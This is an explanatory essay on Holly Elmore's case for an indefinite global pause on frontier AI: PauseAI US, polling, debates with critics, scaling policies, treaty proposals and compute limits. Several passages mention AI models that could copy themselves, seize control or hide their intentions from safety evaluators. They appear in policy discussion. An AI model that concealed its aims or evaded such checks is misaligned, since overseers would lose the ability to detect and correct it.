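# Holly Elmore's case for an indefinite pause on frontier AI

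## What Elmore asks for, and how she came to ask for it in 2023

Holly Elmore is an American campaigner who wants governments to halt the development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems worldwide until people know how to build them safely. She founded and runs PauseAI US, a small nonprofit that organises protests and lobbies lawmakers for that halt. She earned a doctorate in evolutionary biology at Harvard, where from 2014 to 2020 she also organised for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. She then studied the welfare of wild animals at the think tank Rethink Priorities, according to a fundraising appeal by PauseAI US (2024).

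Her demand depends on a few technical terms. An AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, whose values determine how well it answers a question or writes a program. Developers find good values in a training run, in which they feed the model enormous quantities of text and other data while specialised chips adjust the numbers a little at a time, often for months. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Developers have made much of their progress by using more compute, so the largest runs need many thousands of chips and few companies can pay for them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with those being developed to surpass them. In the spring of 2023 the frontier was GPT-4,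 which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released that March.

### The open letter of March 2023

About a week after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

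The six-month pause was meant to give labs and independent experts time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders and strict enough to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories added that they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general.

The letter has since gathered 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, signed on 29 March (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). The leading labs kept training larger models, and no government imposed the moratorium. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, with no time limit. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly backs it.

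By 2023, Elmore had known the arguments about AI risk for about ten years but had never worked on the issue. In an early 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she explained what changed. People in AI safety, she said, had always told one another that the public would not understand the issue and that politicians would think them crazy for raising it. Then the letter came out, and polls taken afterward showed that most Americans backed a pause. She concluded that the Overton window, the range of positions people treat as fit for discussion, had moved, and that going to the public was the obvious next step. Others in the field were less keen than she had expected, so she started doing it herself in April 2023.

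### Her definition, word by word

By September 2023, Elmore had her own definition of a pause: a global, indefinite moratorium on developing frontier models until it is safe to proceed.

Elmore wants an international treaty to pause frontier AI worldwide. She campaigns in the United States and takes most of her examples from there, but she holds that a halt must cover the whole world to be a real solution.

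Elmore departs furthest from the letter in asking for an indefinite pause, which has no end date but need not last for ever. The institute had tied its six-month pause to a programme of work. Elmore told The Inside View that she could offer no such programme, because nobody knows which tasks would be enough. Her interviewer asked her to imagine fifty years in which nobody trained anything larger than GPT-4. She thought that theoretical work, or starting again with safer designs, might succeed in that time. If it did not, people might have to accept that the technology is inherently risky and try not to build it. When the blogger Scott Alexander categorised the positions in a 2023 debate about pausing, she asked him to put her under "stop", given how he had drawn the categories. "Pause" is therefore a rather mild word for what she proposes. She keeps it because she would drop the demand if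 researchers solved the safety problem, and because she wants to preserve the chance of a better future with safe AI.

Elmore uses the word *moratorium* to mean a halt ordered by governments. The letter's signatories had appealed to the labs first, with government action as a fallback. Elmore wants the world's governments to halt development, find out whether the technology is safe, and only then let developers continue.

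*Developing frontier models* is harder to define. In the interview she described the forbidden activity as training that takes "significantly more resources" than existing models did. She said she would rather set the limit by what a model can do, but nobody knows which abilities signal danger. Engineers keep finding better methods, so they could build stronger models without exceeding a limit on resources. Elsewhere in the same conversation she put the demand as "stop developing capabilities until it's safe", which would seem to forbid those gains too. Her 2023 definition fits either version. The frontier also moves. The letter's signatories fixed their line at GPT-4, whereas a halt at "the frontier" would apply at whatever level the technology has reached when governments act, so each year of delay raises that level.

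The last phrase, *until it is safe to proceed*, sets the condition for resuming development. Elmore wants developers to have to show that it has been met. In 2023 she did not say who would judge their evidence or what test they would have to pass, and this seems to me the least finished part of the proposal.

The definition excludes products already on the market, so people could keep using existing chatbots and image generators, and companies could keep selling them. When asked about such products in September 2023, Elmore said they had more benefits than drawbacks. Because they would stay available, a pause would not undo harms already under way, such as misinformation or lost jobs. She claimed only that it would keep those harms from getting worse.

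One critic in the same debate objected that a general halt would also stop many harmless products, and that OpenAI should not have to prove its next model safe before anyone had seen concrete harm from it. Elmore objects to waiting for harm because developers must first build a system without knowing whether it is safe. Someone who expects the first serious failure to be small and reversible has little reason to share this objection, but Elmore told The Inside View that there may be no smaller disaster beforehand to serve as a warning.

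### What the polls could support

The polls mattered a great deal to her decision. In early April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about the letter's proposal for a six-month pause, and 69% supported it. The question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders feared "profound risks", and critics complained that this wording had tilted the answers. In a second poll, on 7 to 11 April, YouGov therefore randomly assigned 1,000 citizens to one of three versions: one with no arguments, one with the original wording, and one that also quoted the letter's critics. Support ranged from 57% to 61%. (Elmore gave the range as 58 to 61%; the difference looks like rounding.) Only about 330 people saw each version, so gaps of three or four points could easily be chance, and YouGov concluded that wording had little effect.

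Rethink Priorities, Elmore's former think tank, ran its own version later that month with 2,444 adults. Its researchers told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed, and found 51% in support. For the rest of the year, the best record is AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that its compilers updated into 2024. It includes YouGov's later polls, including the August 2023 poll that produced the 58% figure Elmore cited in September. It also covers two polls with tougher questions, one by the research firm Public First and one that YouGov ran with the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution.

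| Poll, 2023 | What people were judging | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March (in AI Impacts) | A ban on new research into AI | 24% | 48% |
| YouGov, early April | Six-month pause, with the signatories' fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Six-month pause, no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Six-month pause, with the signatories' fears | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Six-month pause, arguments from both sides | 60% | 20% |
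| Rethink Priorities, April | Pause on some AI research, arguments from both sides | 51% | 25% |
| YouGov, June (in AI Impacts) | Six-month pause | 56% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, July (in AI Impacts) | Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |
| YouGov, August (in AI Impacts) | Six-month pause | 58% | 19% |

Supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more in every poll, and support held steady from April to August. But none of the pollsters asked about the worldwide, indefinite pause that Elmore wants. Most asked about pausing "some kinds" of AI development for six months. The July question came closest because it mentioned legal force, and support there fell to just under half. When Public First asked about a ban on new research, which goes well beyond what Elmore wants, more people opposed it than supported it.

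It was also unclear how much any of these answers meant. A commenter on Elmore's September argument pointed out that nearly half of American adults say in some polls that they support a ban on factory farming, yet no such ban is close to becoming law. People will agree with an idea when a pollster reads it to them and then do nothing about it. On this view, the better measure is where the issue ranks when people decide how to vote. Under 1% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023). Rethink Priorities warned that some answers in its own polling might be "pseudo-opinions". It also found that 72% of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life, and it expected little mass appeal for more extreme positions.

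The factory-farming comparison is weaker than it looks, though. A researcher who had helped rerun those polls replied that support for the ban fell to about 15% the second time. In the same kind of check, support for a pause fell only from 60% to 51%. I think the polls justified Elmore's first conclusion, that an ordinary American would hear the case for a pause without laughing. They did not show that a majority wanted an indefinite global halt, or that many people would base their vote on the issue.

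The polls were also limited to Americans, though a pause would have to be global. Another commenter cited Ipsos surveys in which people in many other countries, including China, were far more positive about AI products than Americans were. Elmore answered that she was working in the United States, which would lead on policy, and that opinions of today's products are different from fears about future ones. Her second point is fair, but the first doesn't explain how other governments would come to join the pause.

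### PauseAI US and PauseAI

Elmore began as a lone organiser. Her first protest was outside Meta's building in San Francisco on 29 September 2023 (the date jacobjacob gives in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*). By her count, about 25 people came to object to Meta's practice of publishing its trained language models for anyone to download, which nobody can reverse. A second protest followed in a San Francisco park, one of seven around the world ahead of the British government's AI safety summit that November. It drew less press, and she suspected that reporters had found a dispute with a named company easier to follow.

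In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore recalls that her first funding came from a grant made out to her personally and from individuals who did not need a tax deduction. The individuals' gifts, of roughly $400 to $10,000, let her leave her job. She then began setting up PauseAI US as a charity, along with a sister fund under the section of the tax code that allows more lobbying. While the paperwork was pending, Manifund, an existing charity, let the new group use its tax status so that foundations could give to it. California registered PauseAI US as a nonprofit corporation on 24 January 2024, according to PauseAI's legal page.

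PauseAI is a separate organisation from Elmore's group, PauseAI US, but has the same central demand. It started in the Netherlands in May 2023, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki, and Joep Meindertsma chairs its board. PauseAI says it grew from an initiative in one country into a network of national organisations, including PauseAI US, that run their own campaigns while it coordinates worldwide. Elmore has described PauseAI as the name of the whole movement and her group as its official American body, legally independent of the others. By 2026 PauseAI's leaders were stressing to prospective donors that PauseAI US had different leadership and a different approach, so neither group's protests or statements can safely be attributed to the other.

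PauseAI US has stayed small. In November 2024 it had three senior staff, annual salaries of $260,000 and enough money to last through December. It asked for $150,000 to keep running until mid-2025, and one supporter gave $90,000. Its reach has grown since then, and in 2026 it counted more than 50 local groups in 25 states and 194 meetings with lawmakers.

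## The 2023 argument for one plain demand instead of a compromise

Elmore set out her fullest case for a pause in September 2023, in an essay for a week-long debate on an online forum for effective altruists. Most of her readers already agreed that AI was dangerous. But Scott Alexander reported in *Pause For Thought*, his October summary of the debate on Astral Codex Ten, that the participants disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help. Elmore therefore wrote little about the danger and mostly about strategy.

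### Pressure from outside

Elmore argued that people in AI safety were using only half of the methods open to them. They did technical research, took jobs at AI companies and quietly sought influence in government. Campaigners call this the inside game, meaning work for change within the institutions that hold power. The other half is the outside game, in which people put pressure on those institutions by protesting, writing to lawmakers and winning over voters.

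Elmore had watched moderate and radical activism work together in animal advocacy. The Humane League, a charity that persuades food companies to promise better treatment of farm animals, also holds protests. The companies know that more radical activists might break into a farm at night and film what they find, so a promise to a moderate group can look like the less damaging option. AI companies in 2023 faced little such pressure to make concessions. Elmore also worried that people who drew a salary from an AI company, or needed its permission to test its models, would adopt its views. And she thought the public could not understand people who warned that a technology might kill everyone while they helped to build it.

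As evidence that outside pressure works, Elmore cited the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage, and the temperance movement, which won a national ban on alcohol in 1920. She conceded that causes are hard to prove in such cases. These campaigns also all succeeded, so nobody can tell from them how often campaigns fail. She answered that the stakes were so high, and so few people were trying, that even a modest chance justified the effort.

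### What the pause is for

Elmore's broad goal was to shift the burden of proof. Companies could develop a model until somebody showed that it was too dangerous, and she wanted them to show that it would be safe before they built it. She thought there were other ways to achieve this, but that "Pause" was the best message.

She also thought a pause would curb every kind of harm at once, from lost jobs to human extinction, so people with different worries could support it. It would give researchers more time for alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. A pause would also still make sense if they never solved alignment, whereas a plan to build superintelligence as soon as alignment is ready doesn't cover that case.

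Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, disliked the long list of harms. In the dialogue that jacobjacob hosted that autumn, he told Elmore that most AI had done good and that society could correct its faults in the usual way, with companies releasing a product, people complaining and someone fixing it. He said only AI that pursued its own goals needed a different approach. If campaigners give three arguments, he said, opponents can answer the weakest and appear to win. Elmore accepted this for a formal argument but said she did not know whether it held for a campaign, and neither of them offered evidence.

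### Why "Pause" and not "Align AI" or "Regulate AI"

Elmore judged each possible slogan by what would happen if people misunderstood it. "Align AI" takes a lot of explaining. Some alignment plans involve building more capable systems, so a listener who half understood the slogan might support what she feared. "Regulate AI" could mean many conflicting rules. Someone who misunderstands "Pause AI", she reasoned, will probably still want AI development to slow down or stop.

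People can misunderstand the slogan. The debate's participants disagreed about its meaning, and Elmore was not quite consistent either. Her written definition covers only development, but when Miles worried that people would think the slogan also forbade deployment, she replied that she did mean both, qualifying this with "I think". Miles was concerned about delays to narrow, harmless systems that could save lives. Elmore claims that the likely misreadings are safe, which is true only if too much caution does little harm. Judging that harm requires both a factual estimate of how much good those systems would do and a value judgment about whether to risk losing it for the sake of safety.

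She also wanted to change where the negotiation started. When people assume progress will continue, any restriction feels like a loss. If they start from the idea of not building the technology, developers have to justify each step, and licences or monitoring look moderate. Elmore therefore expected the campaign to do good even if no government granted the pause. She also welcomed lesser rules that worked slowly. American federal agencies take 3.4 years on average to finish an environmental assessment, and with some experts expecting catastrophe within five years, she thought such a delay would be "a godsend". One commenter replied that slow licensing might hand the lead to someone who ignored the process.

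Miles was persuaded that pausing would be better than not pausing, but not that *campaigning* for a pause would make the world better, because political efforts so often have the opposite of their intended effect. One of the organisers of Elmore's October protest, by contrast, was surer of the campaign than of the policy. Elmore saw a danger in using a catchy phrase, because if Donald Trump took it up, his opponents would immediately turn against it. The only real protection she could suggest was a broad coalition.

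She told critics who found the demand too vague that advocates should say what a law should achieve, which she called its spirit, and show that voters want it, while legislatures work out the letter. Advocates could not control the wording anyway, and every detail a proposal depends on is another that lawmakers might spoil. This is a reasonable account of how campaigns work, but it leaves the hardest choices to legislators, who would still have to decide which models "Pause AI" covers and what evidence would end the pause. Elmore warned in the same essay that AI companies were good at presenting themselves as the experts, so the companies might well end up supplying the answers to these questions.

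### Why not wait

Some people accept that frontier AI development should pause at some point but would rather wait until just before superintelligence, when researchers could study the models most like the dangerous ones. Elmore opposed waiting for three reasons. First, nobody knows where that point is. Second, a pause there would be fragile, because the first developer to break it might reach superintelligence in a single step. Third, nobody knows how long a campaign for a pause will take to succeed, so advocates can't time it to succeed at the right moment.

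She was blunter in later forum comments, written after she became executive director of PauseAI US. She wrote that people were already in too much danger, so the pause should come first and the technical details afterwards. She was arguing against a view associated with the researcher Carl Shulman, who had said that a pause would do more good later and that an early one might use up the opportunity. Another commenter suggested waiting until AI had greatly sped up AI research. Elmore replied that an idea gains support as people grow familiar with it, and that campaigners have no reliable way to time their demands.

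Elmore and Shulman were closer than this suggests. Shulman was explaining why he did not sign the six-month letter, and he said he might think differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers, which is what Elmore wants. Whether early campaigning uses up public support or builds it is a factual question, and neither side offered a test of it.

Her reasons are stronger against delaying the campaign than against setting a later trigger for the pause. People could start campaigning immediately for a law that would halt training only when a specified danger sign appeared.

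### The conditional pause

A few weeks after Elmore's essay, Evan Hubinger defended a compromise along these lines in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Hubinger was a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and had helped draft its responsible scaling policy (RSP), as he disclosed at the top. METR, the testing organisation that helped develop the idea, defines an RSP in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) as a policy in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until those protections improved.

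Hubinger's plan relied on two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures whether a model *could* do something dangerous, such as copying itself to other computers, if it tried. He thought developers could already do this reliably with careful work. A safety evaluation measures whether the model *would* try, and nobody yet knew how to do that well. Companies would therefore begin by promising to stop at certain capability levels, and governments would then turn those promises into law. Once models became capable of seizing control from people, developers could not train anything larger until they showed that they understood a model's inner workings well enough to rule out hidden intentions.

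He welcomed pause campaigners for building public support but found their demand "nebulous". If they knew what should end a pause, he argued, they could ask for that condition in a scaling policy. Otherwise they were asking for a stop, which he thought was unrealistic for now. He expected companies and governments to accept limits on later models first, because they are much more willing to give up possible future gains than something they already have.

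Neither Hubinger nor Elmore could say what test would prove a very capable model safe. Hubinger wanted the policies to include an explicit blank for that test. They disagreed about what developers may do while it stays blank. He would let them continue until a capability test warned of danger, whereas she would have them stop at once. His approach is better only if the warning comes in time and companies act on it.

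There is now some evidence about whether they would. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

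METR had warned from the beginning that voluntary promises would not be enough. When a reader made a similar point about Hubinger's essay in 2025, Hubinger answered that government action had always been the second step of his plan. That step has partly happened. GovAI describes such company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Hubinger had hoped for laws that would block further training until a developer passed the tests.

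Danger signs have also been hard to interpret. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress. On 10 November 2026 the company told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, noticed that Anthropic's report on its newest model, dated the day before, put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, but they would have been hard to read as a clear signal to stop. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, had argued a week earlier that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence, and that a conditional promise to pause is therefore not always easier to get than a pause. He seems to have meant evidence about what rivals would do, but signs of danger raise much the same difficulty.

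Then, on 30 November, Anthropic slowed down without the old pledge. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a delay in training, while Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still did not share Elmore's view. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. In a passage that Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) quotes, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This is again a conditional pause, and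 Anthropic judges whether the condition is met. Elmore had wanted to end that arrangement by shifting the burden of proof.

### Who should have to prove what

Matthew Barnett, who argued against an indefinite pause in the same 2023 debate, asked why developers should bear that burden. In a comment on Elmore's essay, he wrote that through most of history inventors built what they liked and governments stepped in after seeing harm, as with asbestos, leaded petrol and the pesticide DDT. Even American drug makers did not have to prove safety until 1938. He thought societies would have stifled a great deal of innovation if they had insisted on proof beforehand.

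One commenter replied that for the past half century Western countries have expected manufacturers to ensure that houses, bridges and toys are safe. Barnett answered that those rules grew out of decades of experience with the products. He was probably right about the history, but his examples do not much help his case on AI. Societies survived asbestos and leaded petrol long enough to regulate them, and Elmore doubts that people would get the same chance with a very powerful AI. She calls judging AI by the record of technology in general the "technology bucket error". Another commenter likened Barnett's question to asking for proof that moving dragons is different from moving cattle. Barnett said that the dragons' wings and fire were the proof, whereas critics of AI had so far offered mostly theory.

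In the most useful reply, a commenter divided the burden of proof in two. Critics should first have to show that AI could be catastrophic in principle, which the commenter thought they had done, and manufacturers should then have to show that each particular system is safe. On this view, nobody should have had to wait for Hiroshima, or even for the first test explosion, before asking the builders of atomic weapons to show that an accident was unlikely. Barnett saw sense in this, but thought it favoured a regulator that reviews individual models, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines, over a general pause. His opponents answered that if developers may not train a model until the regulator approves it, the two policies differ mostly in wording. They had a point, but Barnett did not want that sort of regulator until people knew the technology better.

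He also distrusted the public as a judge of safety. In one survey of 20 countries, more people called genetically modified food unsafe than safe in almost every country, despite a strong scientific consensus that it is safe. This is awkward for Elmore, who told Miles that most people are averse to risks of this kind and that this seemed right to her. If the public can be so wrong about food, its fear of AI is poor evidence that AI is dangerous. But how much danger people are willing to accept is a separate question, on which scientists have no special authority.

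### Whether a pause would ever end

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, but other temporary halts have become permanent. In 2011, Germany suspended nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out.

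Elmore asks for an indefinite pause from the start, so she does not have to worry about a short one overrunning. Barnett's more serious point is about the condition for ending it. If an AI system might hide its intentions even under close examination, he could not see how a company would strictly prove it safe, and he doubted that anyone would manage it within decades or perhaps even centuries. How much this matters depends on what evidence of safety would be enough to end the pause, which Elmore left open. Requiring certainty would turn her pause into a ban, but requiring the kind of evidence that regulators accept for a new medicine might not, provided that researchers learn to detect deception. David Manheim, who favoured a moratorium, replied to Barnett that governments could allow particular kinds of AI as experts found them safe and keep restricting the rest.

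Elmore told Miles that she assumed any pause would eventually end unless society collapsed for other reasons, and she imagined losing "some decades". Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, defended a similar view in *Live disagreements with people around me* (November 2026). She compared opponents of a pause to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. She argued that people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe, though she admitted that she might be missing something.

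Germany may be part of what she is missing, since its government gave up nuclear power, a useful technology that nobody had forgotten. But other countries kept their reactors. A worldwide AI pause would leave no such examples abroad to tempt governments back, though each government would also know how much it could gain by restarting first. In the forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) gave a different reason to doubt that AI would return. Wolajacy argued that much of AI's recent progress has come from rapidly growing investment, and that this momentum would be hard to recover once lost. Progress would then depend on Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing. This is a good argument that AI would return slowly, but a weaker one that it would never return, because cheaper chips would keep lowering the cost of trying again.

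Barnett did not think a permanent halt very plausible. He was more concerned that a long delay, even if temporary, could deprive people alive now of great wealth and of cures for ageing and disease. He rejected the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that a delay of ten million years could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, partly because it treats living people as replaceable. Elmore's case does not depend on anything so extreme, because if AI might kill everyone within a few years, people alive today have their own reasons to wait. The strength of those reasons depends partly on the size of the risk, which is a matter of fact, and partly on what each person stands to lose by waiting. Someone with an incurable illness could accept Elmore's estimate of the danger and still want developers to go ahead.

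## How the pause would be enforced: treaty, chips and limits on training

Elmore cares much more about whether a policy stops the advance of frontier AI than about how it does so. In February 2024, in the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, she said that limits on compute were only the example she usually gave. She would also accept a law that made developers pay everyone whose writing they train on, if the cost made large models unprofitable. She wouldn't campaign for such a law, because it would hide her real objection that the models are dangerous. PauseAI (2024), the international group, does list a ban on training with copyrighted material among the measures that would slow development.

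Elmore's ideal in 2024 was something like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and get help with civilian nuclear power in return. She suspected that AI would need stricter enforcement because secret AI work is harder to notice. She also thought it might need its own agency.

Elmore gave her fullest account of enforcement in March 2026, in *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe*, an hour-long programme from WXXI, a public broadcaster in upstate New York. She wants a treaty that includes China, with inspections and control over AI chips. An international body might run it, either by inspecting sites, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material, or by being the only institution allowed to do dangerous research. She cited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a model for the second option,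 although CERN has no such monopoly. In 2024 she was ambivalent about a monopoly because she thought even a single developer would have reasons to rush.

Elmore told WXXI that the written proposal is meant to show that a pause is feasible, and that she and her colleagues are "not married to any particular language". Unlike in 2023, she did name a standard for resuming development: scientists should agree that the next step is safe, and the public should consent to the risk. It is still unclear how anyone would measure that agreement or consent.

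### Why the plan depends on chips

Elmore compares AI chips to nuclear material, a scarce physical ingredient that inspectors can count. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, describes a supply chain that depends on a few companies in the *Summary* of its draft treaty: Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A government that controls exports at any of these points can limit how many chips a country gets.

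Elmore also argues that nobody can hide a very large data centre, because satellites can detect the building and its heat. But satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one for customers, and the pause would allow the second use. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the full version of MIRI's summary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. They hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips could later take over some of the checking.

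They would also track down chips that companies already own. A developer who hides enough of these chips can still train a dangerous model, even though new chips will soon outnumber them.

### Where the limits would fall

Elmore's group, PauseAI US, asks governments to regulate AI chips and to pause training runs above an unspecified threshold of computing power. People could keep using systems below that threshold.

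PauseAI's 2024 proposal would forbid training a general-purpose model whose safety could not be guaranteed if it required more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training, had more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), or was expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. PauseAI (2025) replaced the GPT-4 comparison with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86%, so the threshold did not change much.

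MIRI's draft sets lower limits. It treats post-training, the further training of a finished model, separately because developers can use it to make a model considerably more capable with comparatively little compute.

| | PauseAI, 2025 | MIRI, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training forbidden | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, 10¹² parameters or an expected 86% on MMLU, unless safety can be guaranteed | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training |
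| Training that needs approval | Above a set size, for example 10⁹ parameters | Above 10²² FLOP |
| Exemptions | Narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer | Narrow uses, such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation |
| Chips | Tracking and data-centre inspections | Any cluster larger than 16 H100s goes to a monitored site |

Sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips used for AI, cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the 16 would take two years to reach the level of computation MIRI would forbid. They would take a week to reach the level that requires approval, so someone with a small private cluster could break that rule without being visited by an inspector.

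The training rules in *Article IV* of an earlier draft, on the website of MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let the treaty's executive council exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology by a two-thirds vote, even above the ban's threshold. Under the November text, the council at first consists only of the United States and China and acts unanimously.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, shows how much the choice of limit matters. It took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, by an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, and has 671 billion parameters. Both figures are within PauseAI's limits, but the training compute is four times MIRI's limit. The model also scores about 91% on MMLU, which breaks PauseAI's third limit, on exam scores. That limit therefore catches models that PauseAI's other two miss, but somebody has to predict the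 score before training begins, and the developer knows most about the model and has the most to gain from a low guess.

Any fixed limit on compute also becomes looser over time as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer in October 2026 would need about 10²⁴ FLOP to match a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP two years earlier. PauseAI would have had to lower its 2024 limit roughly to MIRI's to keep it equally strict.

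The same trend reduces the size of cluster that inspectors must watch. After four years, a fifth of an H100, about the power of a good home computer, would do the work that 16 H100s did at the start. Scher and colleagues don't want governments to monitor home computers and doubt that they could, so they would also restrict research, including work on more efficient training, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, so governments could check on it through interviews and whistleblowers. But Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that benign and dangerous AI work can be hard to tell apart.

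As a long-term policy, PauseAI proposes limits on publishing algorithms and on improving hardware. Elmore told the Future of Life Institute that she was open to restrictions on algorithms, and that enforcement might eventually require monitoring software. If she is demanding that capabilities stop advancing, some such restriction is probably essential, because a cap on training runs would not be enough.

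### The hardware overhang

Critics of a pause often raise the problem of hardware overhang. Chips and algorithms keep improving while governments limit training runs. When governments lift the limit, developers can use all of those improvements at once and make a sudden jump in capability.

Suppose governments cap training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP for two years, and better algorithms double what developers get from each operation every eight months. After three doublings, a run at the cap is worth eight times as much as it was at the start. Suppose the supply of chips also grows tenfold over those two years. As soon as the cap ends, a developer can use ten times as many operations in a run, and the resulting model has 80 times the effective compute of the first capped one. The eightfold gain from algorithms is spread over the two years, while the tenfold gain from chips arrives all at once.

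Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, has suggested a "moving bright line", a cap that rises on a schedule. With the same assumptions, this is how different schedules would divide the 80-fold gain:

| The cap over two years | Gain during the two years | Jump when the cap ends |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 8 times | 10 times |
| Doubles every year | 32 times | 2.5 times |
| Rises tenfold, in step with the chips | 80 times | None |

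The smoothest schedule has no pause. Elmore wants the schedule in the first row, but she could still use Sevilla's idea at the end of the pause. The cap would stay fixed until scientists agree that it is safe to continue, and then rise in steps. Four increases of about 1.8 times, six months apart, would release the tenfold backlog over eighteen months, though the supply of chips would keep growing in the meantime.

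The example also shows that a fixed cap does little without limits on research. An 80-fold gain is a little more than six doublings, and the cap prevents only about half of them. Similarly, a commenter on the forum post *Is pausing AI possible?* estimated that a strictly enforced compute limit would slow AI development by a factor of two to four.

Elmore thinks the objection is overblown because it assumes that chip production would continue at the same pace. Data centres are the main buyers of these chips, she told the Future of Life Institute, and manufacturers wouldn't stockpile chips that nobody could use. Engineers would take other jobs, and some would not come back. She also cited the research group AI Impacts, which had looked for overhangs in other technologies and found hardly any. When the interviewer suggested that algorithms might keep improving because they are useful for so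 much else, she said she was no expert and did not know.

The pause would ban developing AI but not using it, which weakens her argument about demand. Companies would still want chips to run the models they already sell, and they could use many of those chips for training once the cap ended. But tenfold growth in two years would require making many more chips, which a treaty could limit. In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, better chips alone would take about eight years to produce a tenfold gain.

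The objection gives Elmore another reason not to wait. A cheater with untracked chips and slightly better algorithms could cross the danger threshold, so a pause must begin early enough to leave what she calls a cushion. She said that once developers are very close to the threshold, a pause might be the wrong policy unless governments also targeted the few people able to cross it.

### Could a pause make things worse?

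Belrose, then at the nonprofit EleutherAI, wrote one of the main essays against a pause in the 2023 forum debate. She considered a real global pause unlikely, and expected a partial one to drive research underground or into countries with looser rules, where developers would take less care. She also worried about the overhang, because safety researchers learn by correcting each model and using it to help with the next. If one generation is far stronger than the last, they may not get a chance to correct it.

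She also thought researchers confined to models like GPT-4 would learn little. As evidence, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. People in AI safety then had nothing like a general intelligence to study and, in her view, produced mostly theory that turned out to be wrong or irrelevant.

Elmore answered in 2024 that researchers still did not understand small models, so they had plenty to study without building larger ones. MIRI had become disillusioned with its early theoretical work, but she attributed this partly to its being a small group working in isolation. She found it suspicious that the companies' preferred way of doing safety research also gave them products worth billions. This financial interest is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. Belrose's history doesn't settle the matter either, because researchers during a pause would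 have far better models to study than anyone had before 2020.

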